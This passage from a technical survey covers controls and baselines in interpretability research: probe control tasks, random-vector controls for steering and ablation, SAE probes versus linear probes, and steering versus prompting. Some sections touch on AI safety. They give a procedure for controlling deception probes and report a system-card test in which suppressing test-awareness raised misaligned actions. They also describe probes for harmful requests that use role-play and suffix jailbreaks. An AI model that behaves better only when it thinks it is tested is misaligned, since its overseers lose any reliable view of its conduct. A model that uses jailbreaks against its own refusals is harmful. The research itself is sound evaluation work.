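Although the prefix has the lowest selectivity, which suggests that it learns the most by itself, it learned almost nothing on the random model. Even with real labels it scored 13.14%, barely above the 12.58% from always choosing the most common label. Li and colleagues concluded that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe, so making the control labels random does not guarantee that the representation lacks information about them. GPT-2 cannot have learned the arbitrary labels, but its activations can contain enough information to identify each word, and the word determines the label.

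This conclusion means that selectivity is not a property of the probe alone. It matters less for the original use of the control, since Hewitt and Liang had already used differences in control accuracy to compare layers. The prefix's low score on the random model does not prove that a prefix only extracts what a trained model already represents. A prefix works through the model's own layers, and Li and colleagues suggest that noise in random layers may stop it from learning any task.

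### Controlling for position in a chain of thought

In a language model's long answer, a token's position can be as useful a shortcut for a probe as the word itself. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adapted the control task to this problem. They recorded activations while a model wrote out its reasoning, then copied them, one token's vector at a time, into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They labeled each vector by whether copying it led to the correct answer. Across 25 tasks, linear probes predicted these labels with a mean AUROC of 0.84 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

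Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by estimating position. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two kinds of control probe, and they calculated selectivity from AUROC instead of accuracy:

- *Control by position* gives all vectors at the same position one fixed random label, while preserving the overall success rate. The control probes scored 0.615 on Llama and 0.599 on Qwen, for selectivities of 0.221 and 0.197.
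- *Shuffling within position* exchanges the real labels among vectors at the same position, so each position keeps its true success rate. The control probes scored 0.552 and 0.532, for selectivities of 0.284 and 0.263.

The control by position tests how well the probe could exploit position if position fully determined the label. The shuffle within position tests how much the probe can gain from the real link between position and success, which is little. Averages can hide failures on individual tasks. On one causal judgement task, Qwen's probe scored only 0.524, and its selectivity was −0.021 against the first control and 0.042 against the second.

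Mehrafarin and Konstas kept all vectors from a question on the same side of the train-test split, because vectors from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated. But neither control preserves differences in difficulty between questions. If copying succeeds more often on easy questions, a probe could score higher by recognizing easy questions. Shuffling the labels within each question would test that explanation.

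### A control for a truthfulness or deception probe

The same ideas give a procedure for a probe that is meant to detect false statements or lies:

1. List what else could predict the label, such as the topic, the people or places mentioned, the prompt template, the token's position and the length of the answer. A monitor that reads only the text can help to find such clues.

2. Choose a clue that recurs in both training and test data, and give each of its values a fixed random label. In a dataset of statements about cities, every statement about Paris might count as true and every statement about Lima as false. If the test set contains only new cities, memorizing cities cannot help the real probe either, so the control should use another clue, such as the template.

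3. Shuffle the real labels within each group as well. Suppose that half the prompts use a template that makes the model lie 80% of the time, and the other half use one that makes it lie 20% of the time. A probe that recognizes only the template has an AUROC of 0.80. Plain shuffling hides this by giving about 0.5, while shuffling within each template preserves the two rates and gives about 0.80. A real probe with an AUROC of 0.90 then has a selectivity of 0.10, not 0.40.

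4. Train the control probes on the same layer, with the same architecture, regularization, number of examples and data split. Repeat the randomization, for example ten times, and report the spread.

5. Report the real and control scores along with their difference. Scores of 0.95 and 0.70 give the same selectivity as 0.75 and 0.50. If the claim is that truth is easy to extract, report the message length or the scores with smaller training sets too.

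6. Include training cases in which the true answer differs from the answer that the task calls for. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that the two are identical when researchers train a probe only on contexts where the model is supposed to be truthful. If the task then calls for a lie on a question with two possible answers, the labels become opposites, and an AUROC of 0.2 for truth is also an AUROC of 0.8 for the prescribed answer. Random labels cannot reveal this confusion, because both interpretations fit the original training labels perfectly.

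## Testing steering and ablation against random directions

Even a probe that passes these controls shows only that a property is decodable. To test whether a direction affects a model's behavior, researchers add a vector along it to the activations (steering) or remove the activations' component along it (directional ablation). Almost any such change has some effect, because an added vector pushes the activations away from their usual values and a removed direction may have carried information about many other things. An effect is therefore evidence about a particular vector only if it is larger than the effect of a comparable random vector.

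Random vectors can have a nonzero average effect. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered the open model Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, and measured how far this shifted the model's preference between two answers. Their vector shifted it by 4.23 on the model's internal scoring scale, while 320 random vectors shifted it by an average of 1.12 in the same direction, about a quarter as much.

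### Removing random directions

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) asked which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. For each property, they trained a linear classifier on the activations, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until no classifier did noticeably better than always choosing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives BERT's percentage accuracy when the word to be predicted was visible in the input.

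| Property | Directions removed | Before removal | Random directions removed | Property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 738 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 7.05 |
| Parts of speech, fine | 585 | 94.12 | 56.47 | 12.31 |
| Parts of speech, coarse | 264 | 94.12 | 89.65 | 61.92 |
| Named entities | 133 | 94.00 | 92.56 | 83.14 |
| Phrase beginnings | 36 | 94.00 | 93.75 | 94.21 |
| Phrase ends | 22 | 94.00 | 93.86 | 94.32 |

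For coarse parts of speech, the random removal lowered accuracy by 4 points and the targeted one by 32, which is good evidence that BERT uses this information. For dependencies, the targeted removal lowered accuracy by 87 points, but the random one lowered it by 82. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions of any kind destroys nearly everything. Elazar and colleagues concluded that dependency information is important for predicting words, but removing it lowered accuracy by only about 5 points more than removing random directions. When they hid the words that BERT had to predict, their procedure removed 820 directions for dependencies, more than there are dimensions. Nothing was left, and accuracy fell from 57% to 4.67% in both conditions, which would have looked like a strong result without the control.

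A linear probe identified phrase beginnings with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always choosing the more common label, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT does not use phrase markers at this stage. When words were hidden, removing information about phrase beginnings and ends lowered performance by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions, so BERT may use phrase markers slightly in that setting.

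Targeted removal can also destroy information that merely correlates with the property. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back to the model and retrained the layers after the removal. With visible words, accuracy recovered to at least 92% for every property except dependencies, where it reached only 74%. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that random removal did more damage than Elazar and colleagues' targeted removal in two of three cases. With two more precise removal methods, random removal never did more damage than targeted removal.

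Researchers can also limit general damage when they select a direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues rejected candidate directions that changed a model's predictions on harmless requests too much. They also compared the effect of text added to a request with the effect of random text of the same length. Neither check measures how a random direction would affect refusal. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that random directions reduced refusal only in the smallest model tested.

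### Why a uniform random vector is easy to beat

The simplest control for steering is a vector of the same length that is equally likely to point in any direction. Its weakness is that, in a high-dimensional space, it usually overlaps very little with any given direction. The squared coordinates of a length-1 vector in *d* dimensions add up to 1, so each squared coordinate of a random vector averages 1/*d*. The cosine between the random vector and any given vector behaves like a single coordinate, so its typical size is 1/√*d*. For Gemma 2 2B's activations, which have 2,304 dimensions, this is 1/48, or about 0.02. Any 50 chosen dimensions contain on average 50/2,304 of the squared length, or about 2.2%, which corresponds to about 15% of the length.

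Suppose that 90% of the variance in the activations lies in 50 dimensions. A vector drawn to match this variance has about 95% of its length there, more than six times as much as a uniform random vector. If the later layers respond only to those dimensions, the uniform vector is a much weaker push despite its equal length. For small pushes, Luo and colleagues approximate the change in a model's output as

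KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv,

where v is the direction, c is the strength, and F describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction. KL divergence measures how far the probabilities for the next token have moved. Because the change grows with the square of the push, the matched vector in this example would change the output about 40 times as much.

Steering effects can depend on very few dimensions. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, steered models on multiple-choice questions and identified at most 16 directions per model that strongly influence which answer letter the model prefers. The part of the steering vectors within those directions had 15.4% of their squared length but retained 96.3% of their effect on the letters. In 2,304 dimensions, a uniform random vector would have less than 1% of its squared length in any 16 directions.

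One remedy is to match the vectors by how much they disturb the model's output instead of by length. Luo and colleagues adjusted the strength of every vector, real or random, until each produced nearly the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts. The other remedy is to draw the random vectors from a more realistic distribution.

### What each control holds fixed

The controls in the table all use the same layer, token positions and vector length as the real vector.

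| Control vector | How to draw it | What else it shares with the real vector | What equal effects would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform direction | Draw each coordinate from the same normal distribution | Nothing | Any push of this length has the effect |
| Covariance-matched | Subtract two random vectors drawn with the activations' covariance | The dimensions in which activations usually vary | A typical change at this layer has the effect |
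| Shuffled labels | Recompute the difference of means after shuffling the labels | The examples and the calculation | The correct labels are unnecessary |
| Unrelated concept | Apply the same calculation to another concept, such as formality | The calculation and a consistent meaning | Steering towards many concepts has the effect |
| Random SAE latent | Choose a latent at random and use its direction | An origin in a learned dictionary | Many learned directions have the effect |

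A control that shares more with the real vector rules out more alternative explanations, but it may also share the cause of the effect. Formality, for example, could affect how often a model refuses. Researchers therefore learn more from two or three kinds of control than from many vectors of one kind.

### The dispute over sparse autoencoder errors

A covariance-matched control changed the interpretation of a well-known result about SAEs. In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that replacing GPT-2's activations with an SAE's reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more than moving the activations the same distance in a uniformly random direction. The reconstruction errors became known as pathological because they seemed to affect predictions far more than their size could explain.

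Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with other controls. Heimersheim had already worked with random vectors that matched the mean and covariance of real activations, but that earlier experiment pushed each activation towards such a vector. The direction of the push was

x_random − x_original,

so it also subtracted part of the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim found that this subtraction makes a push more disruptive, which would be unfair to a comparison with SAE errors or latents. They replaced it with

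x_random 1 − x_random 2,

the difference between two random vectors that match the covariance. They also used the difference between two real activations from other texts, and the two versions had nearly the same effect.

The uniform control reproduced Gurnee's result. With the new controls, random pushes generally had an effect much closer to that of the SAE's error, and at layer 6 the two were nearly equal. The match varied considerably between layers, and the experiments used only the smallest GPT-2 model. The results still show that much of the apparent pathology came from comparing the errors with an unrealistically weak disturbance.

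Switching from uniform to covariance-matched random directions also affects claims about SAE latents. Pushing activations along a latent's direction always changed the output more than pushing them along a uniform random direction. Compared with covariance-matched random directions, the latents' directions had larger effects in some SAEs and smaller effects in others, depending on the training method and how many latents were active at a time. A researcher who used only the uniform control could conclude that all these SAEs had found unusually influential directions.

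Sparse autoencoder errors can be systematic even if they do no more damage than realistic perturbations of the same size. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector.

Covariance is also only one property of real activations. A small push away from a real activation barely changes GPT-2's output, so a graph of the effect shows a plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from latents with realistic statistics, and they lacked this plateau.

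### Shuffled labels can recreate the real vector

Some steering vectors are average differences over paired prompts, such as a sycophantic and an honest answer to the same question. For these vectors, researchers shuffle the labels by randomly reversing the sign of each difference before averaging. Luo and colleagues compared this control with directions drawn uniformly at random and with random directions from the eight main dimensions of variation in the activations. They required an adjusted p-value below 0.01 for each control.

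| Control | 95th percentile of the effect | Draws that matched the real effect | Adjusted p-value | Standard deviation of the cosine with the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 0.014 |
| Main dimensions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 0.338 |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 0.577 |

The real vector, with its effect of 4.23, passed against the first two controls and failed against the third. But the four shuffled vectors that matched it had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it, so they were close to being copies. If most of the paired differences lie partly along one common line, random signs make the contributions along this line mostly cancel. The other contributions cancel too, and the average becomes short. Rescaling it to full length restores the common direction, either forwards or backwards. Luo and colleagues estimate the typical size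 of the resulting cosine as

A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖),

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the direction of the real vector, and rms is the root mean square over all pairs. The number of pairs does not appear, so collecting more of them does not solve the problem. In this experiment A was 0.61, close to the measured 0.58.

Luo and colleagues kept the failure as their official result because they had fixed the test in advance. They note that the overlap alone does not invalidate the p-value. It does mean the control cannot distinguish the real vector from vectors much like it. They recommend publishing A and the distribution of cosines, which researchers can calculate from stored activations without rerunning the model.

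The cosines also limit what outperforming uniform vectors can show. Across all three controls, vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 had 73% of the real vector's effect. The three kinds of control differ in other ways, so alignment with the real vector may not explain all of this. But many directions appear to reduce sycophancy in this model, so a direction that does so is not necessarily *the* sycophancy direction.

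### Random vectors with effects of their own

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the language model OLMo towards and away from social events in stories. At one steering strength, a random direction alone reduced the measured share of social events by 6.6 percentage points. Compared with no steering, the real vector therefore seemed to promote social events less (about +17 points) than it suppressed them (−24). Compared with the random direction, it promoted them more (+24) than it suppressed them (−18). Both comparisons showed that steering worked towards and away from social events, but an unsteered model would have been a misleading baseline for the size of the two effects.

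Random directions are an even stronger baseline when the method learns how strongly to apply them. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compared a fixed steering strength with one that adapts to the context. Random directions, and even single neurons, rarely steered the models successfully at a fixed strength but could when the strength was adaptive. A fair control for such a method therefore needs its own learned strengths. If the control then performs as well as the chosen direction, the learned strengths account for the success.

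AI developers have also used random-vector controls in safety tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) examines whether the model behaved well partly because it recognized that it was being tested. Anthropic steered against 14 vectors related to tests, fiction and simulations, of which ten were the directions of SAE latents and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. In 100 test scenarios, the unsteered model mentioned that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time and never took a misaligned action. Steering against any of the 14 vectors reduced these mentions, and steering against some of them raised the rate of misaligned actions, to at most 8 or 9%.

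Ten random latents with the same length as the chosen ones produced smaller reductions in the mentions and no misaligned actions. This is evidence against the idea that steering with any sufficiently strong vector makes the model misbehave. The evidence is stronger for the largest increases in misaligned actions than for the smallest, since a rate of 1% is a single scenario. It also applies better to the chosen latents than to the four vectors from prompt pairs, because Anthropic scaled those separately and their lengths varied. The comparison with random latents also cannot show that the chosen vectors represent only awareness of being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that a vector might combine this awareness with a tendency towards ethical behaviour, but considers this less likely given what the vectors seem to represent.

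Gao and colleagues show that a steering vector can clearly beat random controls without doing what its name suggests. They built vectors from questions in which the letters A, B and C stood for "taboo", "normal" and "expected" behaviour. With the same lettering, steering raised the model's preference for the target answer by 4.63 more than random vectors did. They then reassigned the letters so that A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal". Steering still raised the preference for the old letter by 3.00 more than random vectors did, but the preference for the intended meaning fell by 0.33. Changing the questions revealed that the vectors mostly promoted a letter, which no number of random vectors would have shown.

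### How many vectors to draw and how to report them

A single random vector is a poor control because the effects of random vectors vary so much. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) kept only a few random directions of a model's activations and discarded the rest. With as few as three directions, the model sometimes performed as well as with all of them and sometimes far worse. A researcher who tests only one random set could wrongly conclude that a property is irrelevant.

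As with random networks, the permutation p-value cannot reach 0.05 with fewer than 19 random vectors. With the ten random latents in Anthropic's test, the p-value for any single vector could not have fallen below 1/11, or about 0.09. Using several controls requires more random vectors. With 100 vectors for each of three controls, the smallest adjusted p-value that Luo and colleagues could have obtained was 3/101, or about 0.03, so they increased the number to 320. Random vectors need no training, so using hundreds of them takes far less compute than using as many random networks.

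The standard deviation of the random vectors' individual effects is the right measure of spread for judging the real vector. Many papers report the standard error of the average effect, which shrinks as the number of vectors grows and can make an ordinary effect look exceptional. Suppose that 20 random vectors raise a score by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and the real vector raises it by 5. The standard error is 3/√20, or about 0.7, so the real vector's effect is more than four standard errors above the average. But it is only one standard deviation above the average, and if the effects follow a bell curve, about one random vector in six would do at least as well.

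A confidence interval calculated over prompts or generated texts has a similar limitation. The interval for the random direction in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* ran from −11.2 to −1.9 points, which describes the uncertainty about that one direction only. Researchers should run every random vector on the same prompts as the real one and plot each vector's effect, with the real one marked. They should also report how many garbled outputs they excluded for each vector, because a vector that breaks the model can appear to suppress almost any behaviour.

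## Comparing sparse-autoencoder features with linear probes

A method can beat every random control and still perform worse than a simpler method. In 2025, two research groups trained classifiers on SAE latents and tested whether these *SAE probes* detected a property better than ordinary probes trained on the raw activations.

### Why a few latents might be enough

A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B has to learn about 3,500 weights, one for each activation. With only 20 labelled examples, countless sets of weights separate the two classes perfectly, and most of them rely partly on coincidences in those examples. If an SAE has a latent for grammatical errors, a classifier for ungrammatical sentences may need only this latent and a threshold, so it should learn from fewer examples. Wrong labels should also affect it less, because it has few weights to fit to them. It should generalize better to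 new kinds of text, because it ignores cues that accompanied the errors only in the training data.

The weak point in this argument is that an SAE loses some information, because it computes its latents from the activations and reconstructs those activations imperfectly. With plenty of clean data, an ordinary probe should outperform an SAE probe. SAE probes can help only where the benefit of meaningful latents outweighs the lost information.

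### Tests on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for such conditions on 113 binary classification datasets. The tasks included recognizing front-page headlines, happy tweets and the names of basketball players. The main experiments used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. For each SAE probe, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the classes in the training data, then trained a logistic regression on them.

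They compared these with five baselines on the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on the main dimensions of variation (PCA), nearest neighbours, an ensemble of decision trees (XGBoost) and a small neural network. They tried ten settings for each baseline and used validation data to choose among them.

Their main test imitates a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data. They measured how much this practitioner gains when SAE probes join the available methods:

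gain = T(best of baselines and SAE probes) − T(best of baselines),

where "best" means the highest validation AUROC and T is the AUROC on separate test data. If a baseline still comes first, the gain is zero. If an SAE probe comes first by luck, the gain can be negative. Kantamneni and colleagues call this test the "quiver of arrows". It prevents researchers from trying many SAEs and reporting the one that happens to do best on the test data.

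With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe came first on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. Benefits on a few datasets have little effect on this average, since a gain of 0.01 on each of the 14 would have raised it by only about 0.001. But because the average fell, the practitioner lost more AUROC by choosing SAE probes on some datasets than they gained by choosing them on others.

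Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in four ways.

| Setting | What they varied | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Best method with and without SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95% positive examples | Best method with and without SAE probes |
| Label noise | 0 to 50% of training labels flipped | Logistic regression against one SAE probe |
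| Distribution shift | Translated or otherwise altered test examples, for 8 datasets | Logistic regression against one SAE probe |

In the last two settings, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so a practitioner could not use it to choose a method, and the methods had to be compared directly. Averaged over datasets, SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement at any level of scarcity, imbalance or noise. Under distribution shift, logistic regression generally did better than SAE probes.

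An interpretable latent can fail under distribution shift in ways that its description does not indicate. A single latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", recognized texts containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, because the latent was active on the English phrase but not on the French one.

Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 because the baselines did best there. This choice favoured the baselines, since SAE probes might have done better on some tasks at another layer.

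### How the first positive report changed

Kantamneni and Engels had earlier reached a more favourable conclusion in a post from a two-week research sprint, where they tested SAE probes on over 60 datasets. The SAE probes beat the baselines in 27% of combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 examples. When 30% of the training labels were flipped, the SAE probes beat the baselines on more than 40% of datasets, and at higher noise levels on more than 60%. They called SAE probes a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit. A note now at the top of the post withdraws this conclusion and describes the later results as "substantially more negative".

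The scarce-data test favored the baselines, because the post picked the best of five by their scores on the *test* data. But the win rate didn't show whether SAE probes would be useful in practice, since a method that wins 35% of the time helps only if the practitioner can tell in advance when it will win. The post noted that SAE probes also had their largest losses when data were scarce. The later test measured the net effect of having SAE probes available.

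The reversal on label noise is harder to explain because the two reports used different datasets, SAE sizes and training procedures, although both compared an SAE probe with logistic regression. Google DeepMind's researchers, whose own study is described below, still interpret the later paper as showing that SAE probes might have an advantage when labels are very noisy or data is scarce.

Other apparent advantages of SAE probes disappeared when Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline. One involved information spread over many tokens, where Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes when both used the maximum of each latent or activation over all the tokens in a text. The maximum of a latent shows whether a concept appeared anywhere in the text, but taking the maximum makes little sense for raw activations, because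 their individual values usually have no meaning.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token. When the SAE probes took the maximum over all tokens and the baselines still used the last one, the share rose to 19.6%. They then trained a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to:

score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), with aₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q).

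Here xₜ is the activation vector at token t. The learned vector q determines how much each token counts, and v works like the weights of an ordinary linear probe. With this baseline included, the SAE probes' share of wins dropped to 8.7%. The three percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, so a few datasets may account for the changes, but the paper gives the number of datasets as 60.

Linear probes can also reveal faults in datasets, although SAEs at first seemed better at this. In a collection of texts by people and by ChatGPT, one SAE latent identified the machine-written texts with an AUROC of 0.82, but it was mostly active on full stops. The machine-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop, while the human ones more often ended in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues later found the same fault with logistic regression by running the trained probe over 2.8 million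 tokens of unrelated text, where it responded most strongly to punctuation.

The other dataset was CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that was active on ungrammatical text conflicted with many labels that appeared to be wrong. Logistic regression found similar errors. When three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. The single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on those sentences, so it seems to have kept an advantage over the baseline.

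But this subset is a misleading test because it contains only sentences whose original labels count as wrong. A classifier that reproduced the original labels perfectly would score 0% on it, while random guessing would score about 50%. The latent and the logistic regression were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse than the logistic regression on the sentences whose labels were right.

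The remaining advantage of SAEs is practical. Public tools already describe SAE latents, so the latents take little work to inspect. An SAE can also separate several cues in a dataset, whereas a single probe mixes them into one direction.

### Detecting harmful intent under new jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a similar test in 2025, on a task closer to AI safety. The task was to detect harmful user requests, including those with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's refusals. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 training examples.

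To test generalization, they drew another 3,850 examples from different datasets and changed the jailbreaks. The training data used four jailbreaks, including role-play prompts and a suffix found by automated search, while the new examples used two others. They also turned harmful requests into harmless ones that looked harmful. For example, a training prompt might ask how many words a dangerous request contained, while a new prompt might ask the model to repeat the request in capital letters.

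An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the new examples. Single latents did much worse and could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on further examples of the same kind, but they lost more accuracy than the linear probe on the new datasets and jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suspected that the SAEs lacked latents for chat, but training the SAEs further on the model's conversations closed only about half of the gap.

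Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Compared with a probe on the original activations, these probes had an AUROC at most 0.003 lower on familiar examples but 0.048 lower on the new ones, or 0.039 lower with the further-trained SAE. Because the reconstruction uses all the latents, the restriction to a few latents cannot explain this drop. The SAE must have discarded or distorted something that the probe needed under the new conditions.

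The linear probe was almost perfect, so the experiment could show that SAE probes were worse but not that they were better. However, the SAEs had helped identify flaws in the data. An early version contained questions only among the harmless prompts, which Smith and colleagues noticed because one of the best latents seemed to respond to question marks. They removed this difference and others like it before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe might have relied on these differences and generalized less well.

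Google DeepMind's interpretability team then gave fundamental research on SAEs lower priority, partly because of the harmful-intent result. Smith and colleagues also cited known defects of SAEs and negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. They argued that if SAEs were a large advance, tasks where they beat baselines should be easier to find. The team kept SAEs as a tool, particularly for exploring unexplained behaviour, and said it might return to the research if the main defects were fixed.

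### What the negative results test

Interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that these experiments test a more general idea than whether SAEs work, namely that a classifier generalizes better if it depends on only a few understandable concepts. This could be false even if an SAE split activations perfectly into such concepts. For example, "harmful intent" might combine so many of them that a probe using every activation would still do better. He concluded that the results count against interpretability in general, in a setting where he had seen little reason to expect it to help.

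One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggests the SAE missed the right concepts, either because the model has no such concept or because the SAE is poor. The reconstruction experiment partly supports this reply, because it showed a loss even with no limit on the number of latents. Marks's objection still applies to the probes on a few latents. SAEs with frozen random directions also score nearly the same on such probes, so the scores depend only partly on what an SAE has learned.

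Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents, for example to remove those that respond to an irrelevant cue. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a small version of this on three tasks with distribution shift, using a language model to rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were. On two of the tasks, keeping only the top latent raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the distribution shift had lowered it. Marks had earlier used a related method to stop a classifier of biographies from relying on gender, without using gender labels. A simple baseline that deleted gendered words from the text later did well on the same task. Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had thought, but he still expects the approach to help where no such shortcut exists.

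Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 on a smaller Gemma model. Later designs scored slightly higher in ordinary conditions, but the trend was not statistically significant. Designs released since then might do better, but they would still have to beat probes that already score almost perfectly on some tasks.

### Finding concepts that nobody has named

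A linear probe needs labels, so researchers must choose a concept before they can collect them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this explains the conflicting evidence on SAEs. In the probing studies and the AxBench benchmark, researchers supplied the concept. *Position* argues that SAEs do better when researchers are trying to discover the concept, as when they ask what makes people click on a headline. An unreliable latent also does less harm in such work, because once it has suggested a concept, researchers can check that concept directly in the data without using the latent.

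Methods for discovering concepts also need baselines. Ordinary probes can't be used for this because they don't generate candidate concepts, so the usual baseline is a language model that is given examples and prompted to generate descriptions of patterns in them.

The main evidence for the argument comes from the same five researchers. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained small SAEs on text embeddings, vectors that represent whole texts. They selected 20 latents that predicted an outcome and had a language model describe each one. The descriptions became hypotheses, such as that headlines mentioning surprise attract more clicks. A language model then marked which held-out texts fitted each description, and the researchers counted the hypotheses that were statistically significant when all 20 were used together.

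| Method | Significant hypotheses, of 60 | Headlines (AUROC) | Congress speeches (AUROC) | Restaurant reviews (R²) | Cost for Congress speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 45 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.76 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 24 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.58 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 23 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.65 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 20 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.78 | $11.02 |

NLParam and HypoGeniC use language models to propose and test hypotheses, while BERTopic groups similar texts into topics. The SAE method leads these methods by much more in the number of hypotheses than in how well the hypotheses jointly predict the outcome. HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better than the SAE method did, but Movva and colleagues point out that its best hypotheses for those ratings nearly restate the rating, such as that the reviewer was disappointed.

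The comparison was fairly generous to the other methods, which could use up to 50 times the SAE method's cost and running time. This budget still limited NLParam and HypoGeniC to 20,000 training examples, while the SAE method used all 114,000 speeches and 200,000 reviews. Lack of data does not explain the result on headlines, where every method had the full training set and the SAE method found 15 significant hypotheses, compared with at most 5 for each of the other methods.

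Evidence on comparing language models is more mixed. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran different models' answers through one "reader" model with an SAE and looked for latents that were active more often on one model's answers. In the baselines, a language model described the differences between pairs of answers, then summarized or clustered its descriptions. The SAE method found larger differences on average, at between a half and an eighth of the cost. For example, it found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other models.

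Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, improved the language-model baseline and found that the advantage in quality largely disappeared. They also objected to the measure that Jiang and colleagues had used, the difference in how often two models show a behaviour. If a hypothesis applies to a share f of answer pairs and identifies the right model in a share a of those, this difference is

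f × a − f × (1 − a) = f(2a − 1).

A behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs and always identifies the right model scores 0.10, the same as one that appears in every pair but identifies the right model only 55% of the time.

Kempf and colleagues therefore measured frequency (f) and accuracy (a) separately on 500 new prompts and had language models rate how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis was. Across three pairs of models, the two methods were similar in frequency, accuracy and interest, but the baseline's hypotheses were more abstract. When a newer version of a Gemini model used more tables, the baseline described the change as using tables to organize information, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. Only the baseline detected that one fine-tuned model's average answer length had fallen from 496 tokens to 68. None of the measures covers cost, so the SAE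 method may still be the better choice for very large collections of text.

Both methods missed the planted behaviour in a model that had learned to assume its users were women, because its answers to the test prompts never stated this assumption. The SAE analysed a reader model's activations on those answers, not the activations of the model under study, so it could not detect the assumption either. Movva and colleagues also used SAEs to analyse text. These studies support using SAEs to explore large collections of text, but they don't test whether an SAE can find something inside a model that doesn't appear in its outputs.

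Peng and colleagues cite one example of discovery inside a model. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that when a language model wrote a rhyming couplet, a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended in that word. This suggests the model had planned the rhyme. Interventions on the model supported the finding, but Peng and colleagues report no comparison with a simpler method for making the same discovery.

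## Comparing steering with prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting is an even simpler baseline than a linear probe. To make a language model mention baseball, researchers can steer it by adding a vector to its activations, or they can write "mention baseball" in the prompt. They can also fine-tune the model by training it further on answers that mention baseball. Wu, Arora and colleagues compared all three approaches on a large scale in *AXBENCH* (2025). They list an earlier comparison, *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla and colleagues, 2024), among the studies that found a trade-off between controlling a model and preserving its abilities, but they note that it covered a limited set of tasks.

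### How AxBench scores a steered answer

AxBench covers two layers each of the instruction-tuned models Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For each layer, Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts from public descriptions of SAE latents, such as "layout attributes in a UI design context". The supervised methods learned each concept from 72 answers GPT-4o mini wrote to include it and 72 negative examples, which were Gemma's ordinary answers to other instructions.

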